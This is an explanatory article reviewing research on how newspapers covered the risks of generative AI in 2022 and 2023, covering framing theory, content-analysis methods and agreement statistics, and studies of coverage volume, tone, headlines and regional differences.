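# How newspapers covered the risks of generative AI in 2022 and 2023

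## The technology, the newspapers and the study of news

Generative AI went from a specialist topic to front-page news between mid-2022 and the end of 2023. Researchers, executives, politicians and journalists argued in newspapers about whether the technology might discriminate against groups of people, spread false information, take over paid work, give more power to a few companies or, in the gravest warnings, kill everyone. Media researchers have since sorted and counted thousands of these articles, and much of what is known about the coverage as a whole comes from their counts.

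### Generative AI and its release to the public

Generative AI is software trained on large amounts of text, images or sound to produce new material of the same kind on request. The kind that produces text is called a language model. Engineers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it to predict the next piece of text (a word, or part of one) as well as possible. To answer a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next piece is, adds one of the likely ones, and repeats the process with the longer text. "So it's literally just walking down the line statistically," Nick Diakopoulos, who teaches communication and computer science at Northwestern University, told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), a magazine about the press, for *How the media is covering ChatGPT* (2023). Chatbots such as ChatGPT let users converse with a language model. Because a model is trained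 to produce likely text, which need not be true, it can produce fluent falsehoods. It can also reproduce skewed portrayals of women, minorities or anyone else from its training material, which researchers call bias.

Language models were not new in late 2022. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, recount that Google researchers introduced an influential one, BERT, in 2018, and that OpenAI released the much larger GPT-3 in 2020. But ChatGPT was free and people could use it without technical skill. CJR reports that it had over a million users within days. Reporters could test it at their desks and print the results. Jenna Burrell, research director at the institute Data & Society, suggested to the magazine that it also received so much coverage because it had direct implications for journalism.

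The events that set off most of the coverage were these:

- April 2022: OpenAI announces DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions.
- June 2022: The Washington Post reports that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, believes the company's language model LaMDA is sentient.
- August 2022: The company Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public.
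- February 2023: Microsoft adds a chatbot to its search engine, the "new Bing".
- February 2023: Google announces a rival chatbot, Bard.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable language model.
- March 2023: An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- May 2023: News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind these systems, has left Google and is warning of their dangers.
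- May 2023: AI researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction.
- December 2023: The New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training.

### Who decides what a newspaper prints

Newspapers could publish a warning about AI in five kinds of article, and they endorsed each kind to a different degree.

| Kind of article | What it does | Who decides what appears |
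|---|---|---|
| News report | Tells what happened and what people said about it | Reporters and news editors |
| News analysis | Interprets events, usually under a label, without openly taking a side | Reporters and news editors |
| Staff column | Argues the view of a writer on the paper's payroll | The columnist, under the opinion editors |
| Guest essay | Argues the view of someone outside the paper | Opinion editors, who commission or accept it |
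| Editorial | States the newspaper's own position, unsigned | The editorial board |

Columns, guest essays and editorials are all opinion pieces. "Guest essay" is a newer name for an "op-ed". According to the New York Times' help page *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*, the older term comes from print, where such essays ran opposite the editorial page. The paper stopped using the term in 2021. In an interview at the time, reported by Poynter (2021), its opinion editor, Kathleen Kingsbury, said that the news pages show "the world as it is" while the opinion pages tell readers how it can and perhaps should be.

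The editorial board typically votes on a newspaper's editorials, and the publisher usually has a seat on the board, according to *Journalists believe news and opinion are separate* (Lerner, 2020). Practice varies. Newsday, a New York daily, keeps its owners out of the process and bars reporters and news editors from any part in editorial positions. Journalists call this separation between news and opinion a "wall". The separation has weakened in places. A later CJR article describes how the opinion section of The New York Times now does so much of its own reporting that its work overlaps with the newsroom's. Lerner adds that readers often cannot tell news from opinion anyway.

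Researchers can also confuse these kinds of article. A keyword search in a newspaper database returns all five unless someone filters them, so researchers may count an essay by one frightened scientist as a warning from the newspaper itself.

### Framing and agenda-setting

Nearly all the research on AI coverage draws on two theories of news. One is framing. A frame is the angle from which a text presents a subject. The political communication scholar Robert Entman wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", meaning easier to notice and remember. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) says a frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though it need not do all four. Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War, which presented civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels'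 "atheistic aggression" and recommended American support for the other side. What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

Agenda-setting concerns amount. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw argued in 1972 that readers learn how important an issue is from how much news there is about it and where editors place it. Suppose that a city's schools block ChatGPT on their computers, and two newspapers cover the decision:

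- *Schools block ChatGPT to stop pupils cheating*
- *Schools shut pupils out of software they will need at work*

The two headlines frame the same event differently. The first presents cheating as the problem, the chatbot as its cause and the block as the remedy. In the second, the problem is that pupils will fall behind, school officials are the cause, and the remedy, lifting the block, is left unstated. The wording hardly matters for agenda-setting. If one paper runs either story across its front page for a week and a rival prints it once on page 14, the theory predicts that more of the first paper's readers will come to think of AI as an important issue, though they may still disagree about what is wrong with it.

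On the effect of framing, Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The safer programme was chosen by 72 per cent of people when it was described as saving 200 for certain, but by 22 per cent when it was described as meaning that 400 would die. The effect was large, but people in the laboratory had nothing but the question to go on, while newspaper readers bring beliefs of their own. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone.

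The evidence for agenda-setting began in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential election. McCombs and Shaw asked voters which issues mattered most and compared the answers with the previous month's news. The two rankings matched closely. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, counts more than 300 later studies, most with correlations of 0.5 or higher between the media's ranking of issues and the public's (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation). Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder, in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982), criticized the original study for relying on a single comparison in one community. Such a comparison can't show whether voters followed the news or editors followed the voters. Later experiments, and surveys that return to the same people, partly answer this objection.

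McCombs also says that the influence of coverage depends on whether people find a subject relevant and feel unsure about it. In one study, the correlation for newspapers was 0.68 among people with a strong need for guidance and 0.29 among those with little. Saturation coverage of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky did not change opinion of his presidency, because most Americans thought the affair was irrelevant. Most readers were unfamiliar with chatbots in early 2023, so coverage could have had a strong effect on those who also thought the subject concerned them.

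### How researchers count news

Content analysis means sorting many texts into defined categories, by human readers or by software, and counting the results. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) used human readers in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*. They searched five US newspapers from January 2009 to September 2018 for the phrase "artificial intelligence", found 2,485 articles, and drew a random sample of 399 in proportion to each paper's and each year's share. They set their categories in advance, including main topic, risks and benefits mentioned, and overall tone. Before counting, they trained three graduate students as coders and tested on 40 articles whether the three applied the categories in the same way.

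Measurements of news coverage depend heavily on how researchers clean their search results. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, retrieved 15,539 articles from 18 news sites. After they removed duplicates, pages in other languages and pages that never mentioned AI in the body text, 5,846 articles about AI remained, less than half of what they had retrieved.

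Software can process far more text than students can, but it captures less of the meaning. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used a program to group 3,098 articles by shared vocabulary and called the 14 resulting groups frames. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, objects that such studies often produce a list of topics instead of frames, and by Entman's definition she is right. The label "A.I. & Healthcare" tells readers what an article is about, but doesn't identify a problem, who or what caused it, or a remedy. Sentiment scores are limited in a similar way because they rate only whether an article's language is positive, neutral or negative. A story full of words like "fraud" and "attack" is rated negative even if it reports that a bank has stopped the fraud.

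Human coders bring a different difficulty, which is that they disagree. The simplest check, the percentage of articles on which they agree, flatters them, because two people ticking boxes at random will also agree quite often. The usual correction is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through an example with two coders and ten items. Suppose the items are newspaper articles, and each coder marks whether each article mentions a risk. The coders agree on six articles and disagree on four, so observed disagreement is 0.40. Of their 20 marks, 14 are "no" and 6 are "yes", so the chance that two marks drawn at random differ is 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19), or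 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.442, or 0.095, which means that 60 per cent agreement is barely better than chance in this case. If the coders had disagreed on only one article, with 13 marks of "no" and 7 of "yes", alpha would have been 0.79.

Researchers commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.8 and accept 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Nguyen and Hekman had two people code 210 of their articles and reported an alpha of 0.82 for the people and the software together. Chuan and colleagues reported an average of 0.8, but the two figures aren't equivalent because Chuan and colleagues used a different formula, published by Perreault and Leigh in 1989. It estimates chance agreement from the number of categories alone, however unevenly the coders used them. For Krippendorff's ten items, it gives about 0.45. Agreement scores also don't measure whether the categories were sensible.

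### AI in the newspapers before 2022

Studies of earlier coverage found that business was its most common subject. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, business was the main topic of 35.1 per cent of articles, followed by science and technology (23.6 per cent) and politics and policy (12 per cent). British coverage focused even more on companies. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* (2018) found that nearly 60 per cent of articles in six outlets over eight months dealt with new industry products, announcements and initiatives.

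Most of this coverage was favourable, though how favourable depends on the measure. Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) examined 30 years of The New York Times and found consistently more optimism than pessimism. Obozintsev's *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware study of three newspapers and a cable channel, also found mostly positive stories, even though "runaway science" was one of the two most common frames. Chuan and colleagues found that 24 per cent of articles mentioned only benefits and 22 per cent only risks. The business pages accounted for this narrow lead, with 51 benefits-only articles and 15 risks-only ones. Articles also described some risks, such as misuse, lost jobs and invaded privacy, more specifically than any benefit. They mentioned the threat to human existence too, but only vaguely.

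Criticism grew towards the end of the decade. Fast and Horvitz had already noted rising worry about loss of control, ethics and jobs. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, the share of articles touching on ethics rose from 8.1 per cent in 2017 to 26.8 per cent in 2018. Nguyen and Hekman studied articles from The New York Times, The Guardian and the technology outlets Wired and Gizmodo. They found that the language became more critical over time and was slightly more negative in the two newspapers than in the technology outlets. More than half the articles contained a term from their list of data risks, most often one about bias. Because the list included words such as "racism" and "discrimination", this count includes articles that mentioned a problem without blaming AI for it. The pattern is still plausible, because such terms appeared in 69 per cent of articles about governing AI and 11 per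 cent of those about developing it.

In a large study summarised by Graves-Sandriman, Korneeva and colleagues (2023) found instead that British and American coverage became more positive between 1980 and 2020. The results may not conflict, since coverage could have become more positive over the forty years but more negative in the last few. The choice of newspapers may also explain part of the difference, because much of what researchers know about press coverage of AI before 2022 comes from The New York Times. Ryazanov and colleagues, who reviewed this literature, found a slight negative trend in some studies. They also found that The New York Times was the main source of data in six of the most comprehensive studies. It supplied 1,475 of the 2,485 articles from which Chuan and colleagues drew their sample.

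Interest in AI may even have been fading. In the four outlets Nguyen and Hekman studied, the number of AI articles peaked in 2018 and then fell, which they interpreted as the possible end of a hype cycle. Their data stop in May 2021, eleven months before DALL-E 2.

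## How much was published, and how alarmed it was

Coverage of AI had declined at the leading American newspapers before ChatGPT. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted the articles with AI as a main subject in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. The number was very low until 2015, reached a first peak in 2019, then fell, and rose sharply in 2023.

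### When coverage took off

Online coverage of ChatGPT became significant only about two months after its launch, according to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which tracked stories in a news database for CJR. Reporters had more events to write about by then. In January and February 2023, BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing, and Google announced Bard. Around the same time, television stations began to air stories about chatbots nearly every day, with the business channel CNBC airing the most. Six months after the launch, ChatGPT was getting about as much coverage as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked.

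The busiest weeks in a much larger collection also followed company announcements and political events. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, gathered 24,827 English-language articles about language models from 703 outlets, published between January 2018 and November 2023. Articles about companies' new technology spiked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023, just after Google announced Bard (6 February) and Microsoft launched the new Bing (7 February). Articles about regulation and security spiked in the week of 7 May, after the White House met the heads of large technology companies on 4 May to discuss responsible AI. Xian and colleagues matched these events to the spikes by date alone. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google also became news that month, so the White House meeting may not explain all of the May spike.

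Estimates of the total increase range from about fivefold to twelvefold. Ryazanov and colleagues studied 5,846 articles from 18 open-access news sites, published in the six months before the launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold. They report a tenfold rise in their abstract, but their averages don't support that. In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) covered the same twelve months at ten European and American newspapers and found 273 headlines about AI before the launch and 1,409 after it, a fivefold rise. The New York Times published almost eleven times as many as before, and The Guardian about five times as many.

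The twelvefold figure comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Parliament based on the largest collection, 293,729 articles from mainstream online media around the world. These outlets published fewer than 1,000 articles a month about generative AI throughout 2022 and about twelve times as many in June 2023. The rise was probably steeper than in the two smaller studies partly because Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues counted only articles about generative AI, which had received little coverage before ChatGPT, while the smaller studies counted articles about AI of every kind. They also measured the rise up to a single busy month. By March 2025 the monthly number had nearly halved.

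The sixfold figure may be somewhat too high. Ryazanov and colleagues found their articles through Google, and they mention signs that it favours recent pages, which would undercount articles from the months before ChatGPT. The increase also varied widely between sites. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles in the sample date from before the launch, while BuzzFeed, which was already writing about AI, roughly tripled its coverage. But there was almost certainly a large increase, since researchers found one in every collection they examined.

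### How often articles mentioned danger

To find out whether coverage also became more alarmed, Ryazanov and colleagues used a method from linguistics, where "frame" has a narrower meaning than in media research. A semantic frame is the type of situation a word calls to mind, together with the roles in it. "Warning", for example, implies someone who warns and something they warn about. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the artists fill the first role and the use of the images fills the second. A program labelled the frames in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The researchers then picked out 19 types related to danger, including warnings, risks, attacks, theft and killing.

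The share of articles with at least one of these danger frames rose from 37.7 per cent before the launch to 44.8 per cent after it. Warnings increased most, tripling as a share of all semantic frames as their number rose from 37 to 845.

These results point to a real change, though a smaller one than "tripled" suggests. Even after the launch, only about one semantic frame in 440 was a warning. Articles also mentioned AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8), which created more opportunities to mention a danger. That could explain part of the rise from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, but not why danger frames also grew by about a quarter as a share of all frames, from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent.

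Readers in 2023 saw more articles about the dangers of generative AI more because coverage grew than because its tone changed. The average number of articles in the sample with a danger frame rose from about 50 a month before the launch to about 377 a month afterwards. If the share of articles with a danger frame had stayed at 37.7 per cent, the growth in coverage alone would have raised the number to about 317.

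A sentence about AI helping against a danger can still contain a danger frame, just as it can get a negative sentiment score. Two of the researchers therefore read 400 sentences with danger frames, half from before the launch and half from after, and judged AI's role in each. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. The share of sentences in which AI helped against a danger fell from nearly 30 per cent to about 16 per cent.

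The two readers agreed on about 80 per cent of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68 for the earlier sentences and 0.64 for the later ones, around the level that researchers accept only for tentative conclusions. Still, both readers, a computer scientist and a social scientist, found that the share had roughly doubled. The figures of 64 and 67.5 per cent cover only sentences that contained a word for danger, which most sentences about AI did not.

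The comparison can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of later events. The second half of the sample covers the open letter of March 2023 and Hinton's warnings in May, and each gave reporters a reason to write "warned". Ryazanov and colleagues say that their method doesn't establish causes.

### Fraud, cheating, false information and unnamed risks

Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to specific misuses of AI, such as fraud and abuse, and secondarily to vague, general threats. Faked images and recordings had worried journalists throughout the period, they write, but text generators made new misuses possible, "from cheating on school exams to sophisticated email fraud". The counts in their appendix suggest that the vague threats contributed more. The table shows how many of the 200 sentences from each period presented AI as each kind of danger, giving the lower and higher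 of two readers' counts.

| Danger from AI | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified or very broad risks | 26–32 | 56–61 |
| Threats to humanity's existence | 21–23 | 33–35 |
| Crime, other illegal acts and cheating | 4–9 | 16–17 |
| Lost jobs | 5–6 | 11–16 |
| Individual reported cases | 0–6 | 7–11 |
| All sentences with AI as the source of danger | 62–70 | 128–135 |

Unspecified risks account for about half of the added sentences by one reader's count and 40 per cent by the other's. Crime and cheating account for about 15 per cent by either count. Even when lost jobs and individual cases are included, specific dangers grew as much as unspecified ones by only one reader's count. The program's labels are consistent with this. Words for lying rose from 11 to 127 and words for theft from 21 to 224, but total coverage grew almost as fast, and the difference could be due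 to chance.

The typical new sentence about danger in early 2023 referred to "AI risks" or "the dangers of AI" without specifying any. Such a sentence hardly counts as framing under Entman's definition, because it doesn't even define the problem.

Newspapers still often covered fraud, cheating and false information, but in different ways. Cheating came up mostly in stories about education, a topic to which Xian and colleagues assigned 2,710 articles. One group of these had "text", "write" and "paper" among its most typical words. The education articles were favourable in tone on average, and many dealt with what chatbots could do for teaching, so pupils' cheating appeared as one problem within generally hopeful coverage.

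Xian and colleagues counted reports on fraud and computer security under "regulation and security", the least favourable of the four largest topics. "Attack" and "phishing" (tricking people into giving away passwords or money) were typical words in the computer security reports.

People can use a chatbot to write falsehoods, and a chatbot can also produce them when nobody wants it to. The second problem gave reporters specific events with identifiable victims. The British headlines that Roe and Perkins collected include The Telegraph's "Mayor threatens to sue after ChatGPT claims he was jailed for bribery" and one from The Independent reporting that Google's shares had plunged after Bard answered a question wrongly. Roe and Perkins put both in a category for the negative capabilities of AI, which made up 11 per cent of their headlines. They define this category in one place as techniques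 for committing crimes or harming others and in another as errors that have already happened, so it is unclear from the 11 per cent figure which problem received more attention. Ryazanov and colleagues had no separate category for false information.

### What the articles were about, and in what tone

Alarm is much harder to find in the articles that Xian and colleagues collected. They used a program to sort the articles into 100 clusters by similarity of wording. Two researchers then read samples from each cluster and independently assigned the cluster to a topic. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88).

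| Topic | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' development of the technology | 4,798 | 21.6% |
| Regulation and security | 4,031 | 18.1% |
| Business uses | 3,177 | 14.3% |
| Education | 2,710 | 12.2% |
| Labour and work | 1,925 | 8.7% |
| Writing, music, film and art | 1,117 | 5.0% |
| Finance | 1,049 | 4.7% |
| Healthcare | 1,043 | 4.7% |
| Politics | 1,008 | 4.5% |
| Other | 1,371 | 6.2% |

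The counts add up to 22,229 because the researchers set aside about a tenth of the articles as barely related to language models. The table's shares use that total. Xian and colleagues print somewhat different shares (19 per cent for companies' development of the technology, 16 for regulation and security, 13 for business and 10 for education), mostly because they divide by all 24,827 articles. Their percentages for labour (10), creative work (8) and finance (6) don't match their counts with either total. The order of the topics stays the same. Companies and business uses made up more than a third of the articles, so business remained the main subject, as it had been before 2022. Regulation and security, the topic that includes most of the risks, made up less than a fifth.

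Xian and colleagues used a program to label each article's tone as positive, neutral or negative. It rated 66 per cent of articles neutral and 28 per cent positive, which leaves 6 per cent negative. Articles about business and new technology were rated most positive, while those about regulation and security were often neutral to negative.

These numbers may be unreliable. The program's developers trained it on Twitter posts, and it labelled only about 74 per cent of test posts correctly. Nobody tested it on these news articles. It also gave each article a single label, even if the article praised a chatbot in its first half and criticized it in the second. But Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues, who used a different program and a far larger collection, also found that positive articles outnumbered neutral and negative ones in every period. Fewer than 30 per cent were negative.

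In their examples, many of the positive headlines were about start-ups that had attracted investment or won prizes, and many of the negative ones were about companies that had run short of money or become insolvent. The programs count stories about financial trouble as negative even when they contain no warning about AI. They may also detect nothing negative in a calm, factual report on plans to regulate a dangerous technology.

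Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues also examined 4,813 articles from outlets that fact-checkers or European officials had linked to false information. These articles exaggerated both the promise and the danger of generative AI. One Hungarian site called ChatGPT the best friend of internet scammers. The outlets varied, though, and included The Nation, a long-established American magazine.

### Why the two pictures differ

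Ryazanov and colleagues concluded that coverage had moved towards alarm, while Xian and colleagues concluded that it was neutral to positive. Both can be right, because an article can mention a danger and still be neutral or positive overall. For example, an article about a bank giving its staff a chatbot might describe the product, quote a pleased manager and say in the ninth paragraph that a regulator has warned of data leaks. Ryazanov and colleagues would count it as mentioning a danger, but the program that Xian and colleagues used would probably classify it as neutral or positive.

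Graves-Sandriman found that 240 British newspaper articles about generative AI from 2023 contained more positive words than negative ones, but paid considerably more attention to concerns than to benefits. Writers could describe a product as powerful, advanced and easy to use, and still spend more of the article on what might go wrong. She searched the articles for lists of words, then checked each match in context and removed those that the writer had negated or used about something else.

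The two studies also differ in that Ryazanov and colleagues measured a change between two half-years, while the other study's 66 and 28 per cent describe its whole collection. Coverage can become more negative while remaining mostly positive, as Sanguinetti and Palomo found in their ten newspapers. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones before and after the launch, but the positive score fell by 26 per cent and the negative score rose by 59 per cent. They warn that automatic ratings of headlines have limited reliability, and ask whether even a person could say if "Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?" is positive or negative. Still, their result is the most direct evidence that the two studies' findings are compatible.

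The samples also differ. Xian and colleagues included PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. The two services supplied 3,076 of the 24,827 items, or about 12 per cent. A press release about a company's own product is a form of advertising and is rarely negative. Xian and colleagues placed both services among American local and specialized outlets, and they suggest that press releases may be one reason why this group had the most positive tone.

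Press releases make the coverage look more enthusiastic than it was, but they have little effect on the negative share. The published figures don't include the program's ratings for press releases alone, so the size of the effect can only be estimated within limits. About 6,950 of the 24,827 items, or 28 per cent, were positive. If all 3,076 press releases were among these, removing them would leave about 3,880 positive items out of 21,751, or 18 per cent. Some press releases must have been rated neutral, so the positive share of the remaining articles is probably between 18 and 28 per cent. Even if none of the press releases was rated negative, removing them would raise the negative share only from 6 to about 7 per cent.

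### Headlines

Headlines had a more alarmed tone than the articles overall. Roe and Perkins collected 671 headlines from British newspapers between January and May 2023, each containing a term such as "AI" or "ChatGPT", and sorted them by theme. The largest group, 248 headlines or 37 per cent, warned of impending danger. Another 26 per cent explained what a product was or did. Headlines about what AI could do well made up 13 per cent (89 headlines in the paper's table, although its text gives the share as 11 per cent). Another 5 per cent fitted no theme, and the rest were about errors and misuse, jokes, or journalists' own experiments with chatbots.

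The "impending danger" category covers everything from job losses, as in the Daily Mail's "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", to the end of humanity, as in an Independent headline about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". Many of these headlines reported someone else's warning rather than the newspaper's own. Roe and Perkins sorted the headlines by their own judgement and report no agreement score. They also have no headlines from before 2023, so they can show that danger was the most common theme that spring, but not that it had become more common.

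Headlines differ from their articles partly because they are meant to make people read on. Roe and Perkins note that headlines are often more provocative than the articles beneath them, especially online, where newspapers compete for clicks. Headlines still matter, since many people read nothing else, but a count of them is better evidence of how newspapers promoted their AI stories than of what the stories contained.

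Sanguinetti and Palomo built an index of "AI anxiety" from nine features of headlines, including question marks, references to the future, words that address the reader, threats such as AI replacing people, and wording that makes a machine seem human. After ChatGPT's launch, the index rose by 61 per cent in the five regional newspapers they studied and fell by 7 per cent in the five national ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newspapers with little experience of AI wrote about it more anxiously when they suddenly had to cover it.

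That explanation is plausible, but the 61 per cent is probably too high. It exceeds the rise at each of the four regional papers with a reported figure, which ranged from 16 to 59 per cent. Before ChatGPT, most of the regional headlines came from La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish paper with the lowest anxiety score of all ten. Afterwards, a much larger share came from papers such as the Manchester Evening News, which had the highest. The regional average would have gone up even if no paper had changed its style. The index is also loose, because adding a question mark and the word "you" to a cheerful headline raises its score.

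Headlines in these ten papers became calmer while their number was still growing. The monthly index began to fall in both groups of newspapers in March 2023, but the number of headlines kept rising until the data end in May. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told CJR that coverage of a new technology usually begins with promises, then splits into visions of catastrophe and utopia, and after a few months becomes more measured and starts to cool off.

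### Generative AI and earlier technologies

Newspapers showed more concern about generative AI than about two other new technologies. Graves-Sandriman compared her sample of 240 articles on generative AI with 248 British articles on big data (collecting and analysing very large data sets) published since 2011, and with her earlier research on extended reality, which includes virtual-reality headsets. Coverage of extended reality was strongly positive. Articles about big data gave about equal attention to benefits and concerns, mainly privacy. In articles about generative AI, concerns clearly outweighed benefits, and the most prominent were misinformation and the threat to human existence. As in the American coverage before 2022, writers described the risks in specific terms and the benefits in general ones.

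Generative AI also received more praise than big data. Words such as "revolution", "transform" and "breakthrough" appeared in 64 per cent of the articles about generative AI, against 32 per cent of those about big data. A third of the generative AI articles presented AI as having become mainstream, a theme absent from the coverage of big data. British newspapers seem to have treated generative AI as both more promising and more worrying than big data, partly because their belief in its power gave them more reason to worry.

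Graves-Sandriman's comparison misses the first months of the surge, when many reporters wrote simply about "ChatGPT". She searched for the phrase "generative AI" or a close equivalent in the headline or opening lines, and her earliest article dates from 13 March 2023. Her big data articles also span twelve years, including long stretches when the subject was no longer new, while her generative AI articles all come from its first year as a major news story.

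### What is known about the leading newspapers

There is less evidence on the most influential American newspapers than the size of these collections suggests. Ryazanov and colleagues left out The New York Times and The Washington Post because both charge for access. Their 18 sites include the BBC, The Guardian and USA Today, but also People, BuzzFeed and MSN, which republishes other outlets' stories. The selection was partly deliberate, since they wanted to study what many people read without paying.

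Xian and colleagues had only 128 articles from The New York Times, about half of 1 per cent of their collection. Their university's subscription didn't include the full texts in the main database of large American dailies, so they had to find such articles elsewhere. American national newspapers supplied roughly 1,000 of the 24,827 items, and 60 per cent of those came from The Wall Street Journal, a business paper. These national papers were also the least positive group. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), their average score was 0.15 below that of American local and specialized outlets and 0.07 below that of outlets in other countries. Coverage in the leading papers was therefore probably less positive than the overall figure of 28 per cent positive suggests.

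Newspaper coverage of AI may already have been cautious before ChatGPT's release. Vicsek and colleagues had three graduate students code 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. They found a generally cautious tone and more interest in AI's present uses than in grand predictions. If that is right, the three papers would have had to change less than the popular sites to become cautious. But the coded articles end five months before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether the papers' tone changed afterwards.

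In a study at American University, *Thirteen Ways of Looking at an Algorithm*, Kessler, Ponniah and colleagues (2025) collected 3,770 articles published from November 2022 to October 2023 in The New York Times, film-industry magazines and other publications. They plan to sort the articles into five frames (intellectual property, labour, the use of information, surveillance and climate), each with a positive and a negative side. For labour, the positive side is lower costs and greater efficiency, and the negative side is lost jobs and lower wages. In October 2025 they were still coding the articles and had no results to report. The finished study should allow comparisons between one worry and another, but it won't show what share of all coverage was worried, because the search also required terms for possible effects or harms, such as "copyright", "labor" or "privacy".

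## How coverage differed between countries and political camps

North American newspapers wrote about AI in a darker tone than English-language newspapers in China, India and the Middle East. They seem to have written more darkly about other subjects too, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was specific to AI. Piper and Pearman (2026) tried to separate the newspapers' tone on AI from their general tone in *The Many Morals of AI*.

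### Finding the moral of a news story

Piper and Pearman searched 12 news outlets for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" from January 2022 to 9 September 2024. Four were North American: The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Washington Post and Canada's Globe and Mail. The others were China Daily, Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, three Indian newspapers and three Middle Eastern outlets, including Al Jazeera English. None was British. Many of the 48,201 articles they found mentioned AI only in passing, or matched only because of a name such as Air India. So they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, list each article's three central topics, and kept the 8,924 articles with AI on the list. They also drew 4,000 of the rejected articles at random, a thousand from each region, as a comparison group.

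They then had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash state the moral of each story in one sentence, reduce it to one to three keywords, and label the story positive, neutral or negative. For an article about a lawyer who cited court cases that a chatbot had made up, the moral might be that people should check the output of software, with the keywords "caution" and "responsibility". A moral is closer than a topic label to a frame in Entman's sense, because it contains a judgement and often implies a remedy.

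The words "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias" were more typical of North American stories, while "development", "prosperity", "progress" and "cooperation" were more typical of stories from elsewhere. To measure the difference, Piper and Pearman counted a story as cautionary if it had at least one of 13 keywords, such as "risk", "privacy" and "safety". The share of cautionary stories was 15.1 percentage points higher in North America than elsewhere. The keywords also include "trust", so a favorable story about a hospital that had earned its patients' trust could count as cautionary.

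### Worry about AI, or a gloomier press?

Piper and Pearman estimate that 33.1 per cent of North American stories about AI were negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 per cent in the other three regions. But in all four regions, stories about the comparison subjects were negative more often than stories about AI, at 40.8 per cent in North America and 14.9 to 24.5 per cent elsewhere.

Their main test was whether this generally negative tone could account for the cautionary morals. By adding tone to a regression, they compared negative stories only with negative ones, neutral with neutral, and positive with positive. The gap in cautionary morals fell from 15.1 to 5.0 points. The table below helps explain the drop. It shows the chance that a story has a cautionary keyword, calculated from the coefficients in their appendix for stories that Gemini processed with the first of eight prompt wordings.

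| Region | Negative stories | Neutral stories | Positive stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 77% | 65% | 39% |
| Middle East | 77% | 64% | 39% |
| India | 72% | 59% | 34% |
| China | 69% | 54% | 30% |

North American papers published more cautionary stories largely because they published more negative ones. A story's tone makes a difference of nearly 40 points, while its region makes a difference of at most 11. Among stories with the same tone, the Middle Eastern outlets were practically level with the North American papers, so the remaining gap is with India and China. That gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever newspaper Piper and Pearman left out, so it doesn't depend on any one of them.

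Worry about AI could still account for more than 5.0 points of the gap. Suppose editors in Washington worried about AI more than editors in Dubai did, and so commissioned more stories about layoffs and faked videos. Those stories would be negative and their morals cautionary. Comparing them only with other negative stories would remove much of the difference that the editors' worry had caused. The wording of the prompts makes this problem worse, because they were about how a story represented AI, not how gloomy the story was, and a negative picture of AI is nearly the same thing as a cautionary moral about it.

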